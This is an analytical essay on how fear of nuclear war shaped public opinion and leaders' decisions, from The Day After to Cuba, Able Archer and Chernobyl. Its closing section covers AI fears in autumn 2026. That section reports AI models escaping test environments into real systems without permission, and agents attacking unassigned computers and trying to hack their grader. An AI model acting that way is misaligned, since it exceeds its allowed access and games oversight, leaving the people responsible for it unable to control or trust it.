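The White House had prepared for calls from frightened viewers. The Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* includes the forms staff used to count callers' opinions that night, which had a line for "FEAR caused by reaction to the movie." The first question on the form was whether Reagan was "on the right track" in trying to reduce nuclear weapons. The answers are weak evidence of public opinion because the question was leading and the callers had chosen to call.

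According to The National Interest's *In 1983, Nearly 100 Million American's Witnessed What a Nuclear War Would*, the film "terrified and depressed almost all who watched it". This may be roughly true of the evening itself. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave 37 viewers standard mood questionnaires just before and after the film. Average anxiety rose from about 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and 28 of the 32 people with usable scores became more anxious. Depression and hostility rose too.

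But the distress seems to have been brief. Nineteen of the viewers filled in the questionnaires again three days later, and their scores had returned to about where they started. The other 18 did not reply, and they may have been the most upset. The sample was also unusual, since about half the viewers watched in a Unitarian church and 13 were active in antinuclear groups.

Daniel and colleagues compared the increase with those in earlier experiments. A film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised students' anxiety by 14 points among men and 15 among women. *The Day After* raised it no further, by 11 points among men and 15 among women, perhaps because viewers found it easier to imagine losing a finger than the destruction of the country. It did cause more depression than a film about a slaughterhouse had.

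Daniel and colleagues also suspected that the publicity had let viewers prepare themselves, which resembles Janis's idea of emotional inoculation. But an experiment that Fiske reviewed suggested that the film upset people more because they had heard it would.

### Before and after

The broadcast gave researchers a natural experiment, an event they did not control but could use to compare people who watched the film with people who did not. Comparing only viewers before and after the film would be misleading, because other things happened in those weeks. Researchers can use the change among people who did not watch to estimate how much of the viewers' change had nothing to do with watching.

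Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of people who think about nuclear war every week rises from 20 to 40 percent among viewers and from 20 to 35 percent among non-viewers. Watching the film would then seem to account for only 5 points of the viewers' 20-point rise. Something that reached everybody, such as the publicity, would account for the other 15.

The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) reports that after the film, people had nuclear war on their minds more, thought they had less chance of surviving one, and had less desire to survive. Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched, and Schofield and Pavelchak thought the controversy around the film had contributed to its effect.

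They called the reactions "depressive", partly because people also felt less able to help prevent a war. Yet the same people, especially those who had watched, were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a film that frightened people without offering a remedy would discourage them. Schofield and Pavelchak's results suggest that he was right about discouragement but wrong about intentions. Stating an intention is easier than acting on it, though. Some people did call an antinuclear telephone number or contact Physicians for Social Responsibility, but Fiske says they mostly wanted information.

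The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also questioned the same people before and after the film. In Fiske's summary of their results, people thought more about nuclear war if they had read about it in newspapers or discussed it with others, and the film increased worry most among less-educated viewers. People became much more pessimistic about practical details of survival, such as shelters, medical care, food and rebuilding. The film had depicted these things, so people seem to have learned from it, or at least believed it.

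People's answers depended on how researchers asked about nuclear war, as they had with children. *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (Miller and Quarles, 1984) surveyed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, by telephone before the film and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers rated it no more important than non-viewers did. The film seems to have made people think of nuclear war more readily without changing how it ranked among their concerns.

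The two studies Fiske cites found that the extra attention faded within several weeks. The emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks, longer than the three days reported by Daniel and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a person can be calm on Wednesday evening and still worry more about nuclear war than before the film.

### Opinions on policy

Fiske concluded that the film had no measurable effect on what people wanted the government to do. She cites fourteen reports, which amount to about eleven separate studies, since two are news articles and two come from Schofield and Pavelchak. Support for arms control, views on defense spending, and trust in leaders' handling of war and peace did not change. Fiske adds that people's sense of political efficacy did not change either, but Schofield and Pavelchak's later report contradicts this.

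The best evidence on how the film affected views on policy comes from a national telephone survey by William Adams and his students and colleagues at George Washington University. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) describes 510 interviews that evening before the film began and 418 after it ended. Support for a mutual freeze and opposition to unilateral disarmament did not change. People did not think nuclear war was any more likely, or would be any worse, than before.

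With samples of this size, chance alone can easily shift a figure near 77 percent by as much as five points. The survey therefore rules out a large change in viewers' opinions, but not a change among, say, 3 percent of them, or 3 million people. The other studies make even a change that small less likely, though many were small and local.

The one clear change helped Reagan. Adams asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, who was seeking the Democratic nomination. The share who declined to pick either man rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent after it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. That is possible, but some of the people interviewed afterward may also have just heard Shultz assure them that the administration wanted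 fewer weapons, in which case the discussion helped Reagan more than the film helped the freeze.

Adams and his colleagues also checked what people did. They looked at messages to Congress, the White House, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass movement.

### Why the film changed so few minds

Fiske's main explanation is that salience pushed viewers further in the direction they already leaned, as it had with activists and survivalists. A television news program followed two families who had taken opposite sides in public demonstrations. The Levys, who favored deterrence, called the film propaganda that would weaken the country's defenses. The Bartons, who favored a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Neither family could name a scene that had supported or challenged its position.

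If many viewers reacted like this, both sides would have felt more strongly while the number of people on each side stayed the same. A survey that only measures whether people favor a freeze would miss this change. The film could therefore have made the argument about policy more heated even if it had "no effect on policy preferences."

Fiske also thought that support for a freeze was already so high that it had little room to grow. This is only part of the explanation, because nearly a quarter of the public did not support a freeze and could have changed their minds. Americans were much more divided about defense spending, and their opinions on that did not move either.

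Her remaining explanation seems better. *The Day After* showed that nuclear war would be terrible, which hardly anyone disputed, and gave no advice about preventing it. No character expresses a political opinion. Reagan said two days later that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know", and that his policies were meant to prevent such a war. Supporters of a nuclear freeze could say the same about their proposal. Viewers could believe every scene and still have no reason to switch sides. Hopkins had recognized this before the broadcast, when he urged conservatives to agree that nuclear war would be horrific and argue about how to prevent it.

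### How much the comparisons can show

Viewers and non-viewers differed before the film aired. The University of Connecticut project *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found no effect of seeing the film, but people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch it. If researchers had only compared viewers with non-viewers afterward, they might have credited the film with an interest in politics that viewers already had. Viewers may also have expected to be deeply affected and reacted accordingly, a concern that Cross and Saxe (1984) raised in their paper *The Day After*, based on a survey of 435 randomly chosen residents of the Boston area.

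The publicity was a bigger problem, because almost nobody had avoided the articles, interviews and classroom discussions. The comparison group had therefore received part of the treatment. When viewers and non-viewers changed by similar amounts, the film may have had little effect, or the publicity may already have had most of the effect the film would have had. Other news could also explain a change in both groups, since NATO's new missiles were arriving in Europe that month. Even being interviewed about nuclear war can make a person think about it more.

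Small student samples sometimes gave odd results. Steyaert tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film. Those who watched it became more negative about nuclear weapons, while those who didn't became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. He suggested that the non-viewers had been thinking about the subject without the film's images in mind, but it would take a larger study to make that explanation convincing.

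Most researchers also looked for changes only over hours or weeks, so they could not detect a film's slow influence on, for example, a teenager who had yet to vote. Six months after the broadcast, one high school senior told the New York Times that the film had probably helped to make nuclear weapons a major factor in their first vote. Another said he and his friends thought it was a "flop" and had soon stopped talking about it.

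### Two other films

Donald Granberg and his colleague Faye had already tested the effects of a much grimmer film on viewers in 1970. *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* was a short documentary that used Japanese footage of the bombed cities and showed real burned bodies. Fiske reports that it made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war but did not affect their views on nuclear policy.

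The similarity is useful because the circumstances were so different. In 1970 the public was paying little attention to nuclear war, and no national controversy had shaped viewers' reactions in advance. The documentary was therefore probably responsible for most of the anxiety in Granberg and Faye's study, whereas in 1983 nobody could separate the film's effect from that of the publicity around it. Frightening images seem able to upset people without publicity, but opinions on policy did not change in either case.

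In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a miniseries about life in the United States under Soviet domination, and this time liberals feared the effect on the public. Adams again polled people before and after the broadcast, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987). Beforehand, 45 percent thought the country spent too much on its military and 15 percent thought it spent too little. Among viewers afterward, the figures were 42 and 15 percent. The share who thought Americans took their freedoms for granted went from 80 to 78 percent. *Amerika* played on fear of the Soviet Union rather than fear of the bomb, but it changed opinion about as little as *The Day After* had.

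### Did it help end the Cold War?

The surveys from the weeks after the broadcast contradict the claim in Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) that the film had "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons." Nobody has produced evidence that it caused a later shift. Public fear was not rising when the film appeared. Powell found that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling.

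David Craig, a television producer and academic who wrote a book subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*, argues instead that the film mattered because it changed Reagan's rhetoric and policy. He told the broadcaster GBH that it caused only a "nominal shift in public opinion", because most people already favored disarmament. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) also credits the events of fall 1983, including the film, with a "stark reversal" by Reagan.

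Reagan wrote that the film had left him "greatly depressed", and surveys of the public cannot refute a claim about its effect on him. But the timing of events shows little sign of a reversal. He had already said that a nuclear war could not be won a year and a half before the film aired. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the superpowers returned to arms talks.

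## Leaders who dreaded nuclear war and what they did

*The Day After* could have mattered without changing public opinion if it frightened Reagan, who commanded the American arsenal. Reagan, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Gorbachev all dreaded nuclear war and said so in diaries, letters or conversations. It is harder to tell whether the dread changed what they did. A frightened leader may carry out a plan he had already made, or may describe his fear mainly to win concessions. Fear may also convince him that he needs more nuclear weapons.

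### Kennedy and Khrushchev

Khrushchev learned what nuclear weapons could do when he became head of the Soviet Communist Party in 1953. He later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that he couldn't sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that nobody could ever use them. This did not make him cautious, since he could safely threaten American leaders if they felt the same way. In the late 1950s he exaggerated his missile force and demanded that Western troops leave Berlin.

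In July 1961 Kennedy and his National Security Council heard an estimate of what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. Secretary of State Dean Rusk remembered him saying after a briefing of this kind, "And we call ourselves the human race." Five days after the July meeting, Kennedy went on television to ask for more soldiers, more weapons and more fallout shelters because of the Berlin crisis. He was appalled by nuclear war but also thought looking weak might cause one.

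Both men therefore dreaded nuclear war before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but still took the steps that led to the crisis. Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to deter an American invasion and partly to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. Kennedy answered with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had thought the odds of war were between one in three and even.

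Once the confrontation began, Kennedy and Khrushchev both became much more careful. On October 24 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter so defiant that Kennedy expected Soviet ships to run the blockade. But according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent it, and they did so more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line. The order is good evidence that Khrushchev was being cautious, because he was hiding his caution from Kennedy.

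His next letter, dated October 26, was more personal. In the embassy's translation, the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he wrote that he had been through two wars and knew that a war ends only when it "has rolled through cities and villages, everywhere sowing death and destruction." He compared the two governments to people pulling on a rope with the "knot of war" tied in it. The harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would get, until nobody could untie it. He then offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. Soviet military specialists would then no longer be needed there.

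Khrushchev was bargaining as well as confiding, and dwelling on the horrors of war could help persuade his opponent to give way. He insisted that the missiles were purely defensive and called the blockade piracy. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

That same day, October 27, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy held off the retaliation that he and his advisers had planned for such a case. In recordings of that day's meetings, he argues against most of his advisers that exchanging the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba would look like "a very fair trade." He publicly accepted the bargain of October 26, and his brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed too. The claim that fear of nuclear war restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the crisis is well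 supported, because each gave up something he valued when he could have escalated.

The crisis also left them wanting a faster way to communicate. The American embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's letter of October 26 at 4:43 p.m., and the last part of it reached Washington roughly half a day later. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between the capitals, and the claim that the crisis led to this agreement is also well supported. American officials had proposed something similar before the crisis, but both sides treated it as urgent only afterward.

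The crisis's effect on the test ban is less certain, though fear from the crisis plausibly helped to produce the treaty. Khrushchev suggested in a letter to Kennedy on October 27, 1962 that a settlement over Cuba might make it easier to ban nuclear tests, and Kennedy named a test ban as a priority in his reply the next day. But talks then stalled for months over inspections. The United States and Britain had also offered a treaty very similar to the final one in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis may have changed Khrushchev's mind, but by the summer of 1963 he was also quarreling with China, which wanted its own bomb, and people in many countries were protesting against fallout.

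Some Soviet officials drew a different lesson from the crisis. The diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet missile force grew quickly for the rest of the decade, though some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

### Reagan in the fall of 1983

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on October 10, almost six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed." People who think the film changed him often leave out the rest of his reaction, which was that the country must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war. On November 18, in another *Diary Entry* (1983), he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to say it showed "why we must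 keep on doing what we're doing." He did fear nuclear war, but he took that fear as a reason to continue the policy he already had.

Also on November 18, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He called this a "most sobering experience." In a March 1982 exercise, according to his aide Thomas Reed, he had already watched red dots marking Soviet nuclear strikes spread over a map of the United States until they covered it. He had asked in October 1981 for the November 18 briefing, so his interest in the subject did not come from the film.

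Reagan's entry for November 18 also contains a new thought, that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government should tell them nobody intended to attack, without being soft on them. On January 16, 1984, he gave a notably friendlier speech about the Soviet Union. In the text published by the Reagan Library (1984), he called reducing the risk of war "priority number one" and said he dreamed of the day nuclear weapons would be gone from the earth. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and comparing notes about their children.

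The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this was a real change of policy and that fear caused it. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarizes her case. On October 31 a senior State Department official, Kenneth Dam, called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to American security, but by January Reagan was saying that the greatest threat was nuclear war itself. Reagan had lived through several alarming events between September and November: Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, he saw the film, he heard the war-plan briefing, and Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, the airliner's destruction also alarmed him because it suggested that a series of human errors could end in nuclear disaster.

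Fischer rightly takes Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons seriously, and the explanation also accounts for his friendlier tone more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. But it works only if these events changed his mind, and it isn't clear that he knew what had happened during the NATO exercise.

### The Able Archer exercise

Able Archer 83 was the November 1983 edition of a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's official history, quotes a 1990 report by an intelligence advisory board to the president. Soviet commanders put parts of at least two air armies on alert and grounded nearly all flights except intelligence missions. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board thought Soviet military leaders "may have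 been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though it found the depth of their concern hard to judge.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), disputes this using archives from Warsaw Pact countries and interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's system for sending nuclear release orders and believed they would recognize a real order. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down the airliner in September, but not over Able Archer, and at its next meeting, on November 15, it discussed domestic matters. Much of the case for a war scare comes from one man, the KGB officer and British double agent Oleg Gordievsky, who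 remembered an alarming telegram that nobody has found in the archives.

One of Miles's arguments is weaker because it depends on an uncertain date. He says the alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise moved on to simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when anyone expecting a real attack would have been most worried. The advisory board said only that the alert had ended by November 11, the day the exercise finished. Many Soviet military and intelligence records also remain closed.

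The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that presses governments to release documents, still thinks the fear was genuine. It reports that the State Department quietly deleted 15 pages about Able Archer from the official history. The deleted pages included a 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, an American general, who wrote that one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." The group also cites a confidential Soviet military analysis from February 1984, according to which NATO's exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. Miles and the Archive may both be partly right, since air commanders in East Germany and Poland could have prepared for war even if the Politburo was not alarmed. Their preparations could have been dangerous even if no Soviet leader was thinking of striking first.

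It is unclear what Reagan had heard about the Soviet alert when his tone changed. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) contrasts his reaction with that of senior CIA officials, who dismissed the war scare as propaganda for more than a year. But the Office of the Historian found no document informing him of the alert, and says that what prompted his remark about Soviet paranoia "remains unclear." American analysts did not learn the extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise, about a week after he wrote the remark.

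A simpler source for it is a memo that Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, sent him on November 16, saying that people returning from the Soviet Union uniformly described great anxiety there. Reagan could have had this in mind two days later without knowing anything about Able Archer.

McFarlane played down the effect on Reagan. In a 1988 account that Miles quotes in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), he said the president thought the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid. Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and it shows that he wanted to reassure the Soviets. But he had not decided whether their fear was real. According to talking points for early 1984, which the National Security Archive quotes, he was to ask his ambassador to Moscow whether "Soviet leaders really fear us"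 or whether it was propaganda. By June, the CIA's director was telling him that the Soviet military was making sacrifices large enough to suggest real fear, but that was five months after the speech. The claim that Able Archer caused Reagan's change of tone is weak, though more general reports of Soviet anxiety plausibly contributed.

### Other explanations for the speech

Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for years. Law & Liberty's *Getting Reagan Right* cites his diary and speeches from 1981 as evidence that he held this goal before 1984. On March 23, 1983, more than six months before he saw the film, he announced a research program for a missile shield and asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." His adviser Martin Anderson traced Reagan's interest in the idea to a 1979 visit to the North American air defense headquarters, where an officer told him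 that the country could not stop even one incoming missile. Other officials supported the shield for other reasons, such as pressuring the Soviet Union, but good evidence supports the claim that Reagan's own dread of nuclear war helped produce it. Soviet leaders, however, saw the shield as preparation for a first strike.

His government had also begun talking to the Soviet Union before the frightening fall of 1983. In January of that year he signed a directive that made arms control one of four subjects for dealing with the Soviets, as the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* explains. That winter he met the Soviet ambassador for two hours. Secretary of State Shultz planned a series of meetings with his Soviet counterpart, but the attack on the airliner disrupted the plan. The January 1984 speech therefore looks more like a resumption of this effort than a reversal.

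The best evidence about the speech comes from a breakfast meeting on November 19, the day before ABC showed the film. Reagan had ordered a small group of officials to review Soviet policy in secret on November 16, two days before the war-plan briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted the review.

The minutes, in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes* (1983), list the officials' reasons for wanting a clear statement of policy. McFarlane said that the United States had repaired its defenses and was "in a position of strength." Vice President Bush said the public was uneasy because it thought the superpowers weren't communicating. Others mentioned the coming election, the allies, and critics who thought Reagan wasn't serious about negotiating. Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior diplomat, wanted to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Nobody in the minutes mentions the film, the briefing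 or Able Archer. But Reagan was not at the meeting, and officials rarely record in minutes that the president is frightened.

The Hoover Institution takes McFarlane's reason further and argues that Reagan had one strategy from the start, to rebuild American strength first and negotiate afterward. The speech supports this, since Reagan opened with American recovery and said that people who saw a greater danger of war were "profoundly mistaken." Someone who had just concluded that war had nearly broken out would be unlikely to say that, unless he wanted to calm the public. The explanation is plausible, but Reagan may have exaggerated how neatly his policies fitted together, and the buildup was far from finished in 1983.

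The election plausibly influenced the timing too, but it does not explain why Reagan kept pursuing deep cuts after he won. The allies clearly mattered as an audience, because American missiles were arriving in Europe amid protests. Another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian quotes an American official's recollection that the West German foreign minister danced for joy when he read the speech. Reagan wrote that he and his staff had crafted the speech to counter Soviet propaganda that he was insincere about peace. Allied pressure is also a plausible cause, and these explanations are compatible.

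The claim that the film alone reversed Reagan's policy is weak. It is plausible that the film strengthened a conviction he already had, but this is nearly impossible to test.

### Gorbachev and Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, and hundreds of thousands of workers eventually took part in the cleanup. When Gorbachev finally spoke about it on television on May 14, he said the accident showed what an abyss nuclear war would open. He later wrote that one large Soviet missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

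Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 in January 1986, months before the Chernobyl accident that April. The claim that Chernobyl turned him against nuclear weapons is therefore weak. He also badly wanted to cut military spending, because the economy was in trouble and the price of oil, a major Soviet export, had just collapsed.

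Chernobyl may have weakened Soviet resistance to the arms agreements that followed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, said the disaster made the nuclear danger concrete for Soviet people, who had thought of it as abstract. Generals who had planned for nuclear war could see how hard it was to deal with a single burning reactor.

### When fear led to more weapons

In early 1950 the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb and communists had won the civil war in China. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the writing of NSC-68, a secret policy paper that called for a rapid military buildup. The paper warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs and be tempted to launch a surprise attack. The number was a reasonable guess, since later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1954 at about 150.

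NSC-68 was also meant to frighten. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later admitted that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials so that the president could act. President Truman did not approve it at first and asked what it would cost. North Korea invaded South Korea that June, and American military spending then roughly tripled. There is good evidence that fear drove this buildup, but the fear came from the invasion at least as much as from NSC-68.

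In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a panel of experts delivered the Gaither report to President Eisenhower. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The panel recommended spending about $44 billion over several years, more than a full year's defense budget. Over half was for fallout shelters, and the rest was mostly for missiles and getting bombers into the air faster.

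Eisenhower dreaded nuclear war as much as the panel did, but he turned down the shelters and most of the new spending it proposed. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he told them. He did speed up some missile programs. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence knew that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles, but Kennedy went on to build about a thousand of one American type alone. The panel's fear plausibly contributed to this buildup, but Sputnik had alarmed the country before the report arrived.

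Eisenhower's restraint had limits. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to about 20,000 while he was president. He feared nuclear war, but he relied on the threat of it because nuclear weapons were cheaper than a large army.

### What decided the direction

A leader who fears nuclear war can try to make a deal with the enemy or try to deter him, and the strength of the fear doesn't determine which. Reagan is the best case for comparison, because his feelings about nuclear weapons changed much less than his results. In January 1984 he offered to talk, and the official Soviet news agency dismissed the speech as propaganda. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was dying, and his successor lasted about a year. In December 1987 Reagan signed the treaty on medium-range missiles, essentially on the terms he had proposed in 1981. The big change in between was that Gorbachev had come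 to power, which is good evidence that a willing partner made the difference in this case. NSC-68, by contrast, argued that serious bargaining with Stalin was unlikely until the West was much stronger.

Leaders who both want to reduce the nuclear danger also need a step they can both accept. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev, who both dreaded nuclear war, came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's planned missile shield to laboratories, and Reagan, who saw the shield as protection against nuclear war, refused. The 1963 test ban was far more modest, and it succeeded partly because it needed no inspectors.

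Leaders also need protection from critics at home. Reagan's long record as an anticommunist made it hard to call him naive, and the Senate approved his missile treaty by 93 votes to 5. A partner, a workable step and protection at home plausibly work together to determine what a leader's fear leads to, but with so few cases it is easy to pick factors that fit.

Kennedy got his political cover by keeping the deal over the missiles in Turkey secret. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (1969), describes the president covering his mouth with his hand and clenching his fist as he waited for news of the Soviet ships. But Sorensen, who edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death, later admitted that he had removed the explicit reference to the trade. For years most Americans believed that Kennedy had won by refusing to give way. Vice President Lyndon Johnson apparently believed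 it too, because nobody had told him about the deal, and he soon had crises of his own to manage.

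## Public fear of AI in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote on the social platform X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Many Americans already believed something similar, but within a week dozens of members of Congress were calling for action and the head of Anthropic was calling for slower progress. By early December, none of the main federal bills had become law.

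### A week of warnings

That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already alarmed people by announcing, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gotten into real computer systems without permission. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

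Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of this was ">10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

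Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but he gave the probability as his own. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* combined the two statements, describing a warning that his company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade. Many people probably understood the warning that way.

If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years comes to about 1 percent a year, since 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.9. Americans' answers in the early 1980s implied roughly the same yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. But Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent, and he may expect the later years to be more dangerous. There is no record of past cases to check his figure against. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen unreleased models, but admitted that the warnings were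 "impossible to validate or appraise."

That Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that gives two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which might outrun people's ability to control it. The second was one of the summer's incidents, which disturbed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computers they weren't told to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

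His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting progress. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that heads of other large AI companies joined the call. Unlike *The Day After*, these warnings were soon followed by a proposed remedy, but an ordinary reader could not carry out any of its steps.

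Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A view may be a glance at a phone, and one person can account for several, so this number is hard to compare with the similar-sized audience for *The Day After*.

### What people believed and how much they worried

In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. "Somewhat likely" is vague, as it was in the nuclear polls. Still, most people had evidently come across the idea that AI might destroy humanity before September 2026 and did not think it absurd.

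After the warnings, pollsters mostly asked about risk and concern rather than likelihood. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In another September poll, covered in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

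Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sensibly be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival without calling extinction likely, so the difference between the 53 and 73 percent doesn't show that fear rose by 20 points. Only 38 percent were very concerned. Quinnipiac also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

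There is better evidence that fear rose over a longer period, though apparently not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Two surveys three years apart can't show when liberals became more worried, so Coxon may have had little to do with the change. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump, a Republican, opposed slowing AI down, and some of his supporters may have been following his lead.

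The gap between belief and worry looks widest when the danger is personal. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. About twice that share of adults had called the destruction of humanity likely, even though it would also end every job. The questions and samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap resembles the one Fiske found between belief and worry about nuclear war.

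For some people, jobs were clearly the main fear. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on a September poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night, "loading and unloading." His picture is much more detailed than "AI destroys humanity."

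None of these figures shows how often people thought about AI, though the most useful thing to know about teenagers' fear of nuclear war was how often they thought about it. The polls also questioned adults, so finding out whether teenagers' worry rose in September, and how long it lasted, would take a repeated national survey like Bachman's. Therapists can report that some patients are afraid of AI, but not how common the fear is. A survey by a company that sells therapy is weaker evidence still, because the company benefits if many people seem to need treatment.

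Other issues also competed with AI for people's attention. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that voters gave the highest priority to the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Asking people to rate issues is a weaker test of salience than asking them to name issues unprompted. But AI, which most people had called likely to destroy humanity, was not among voters' top three priorities seven weeks after the warnings.

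### What people wanted done

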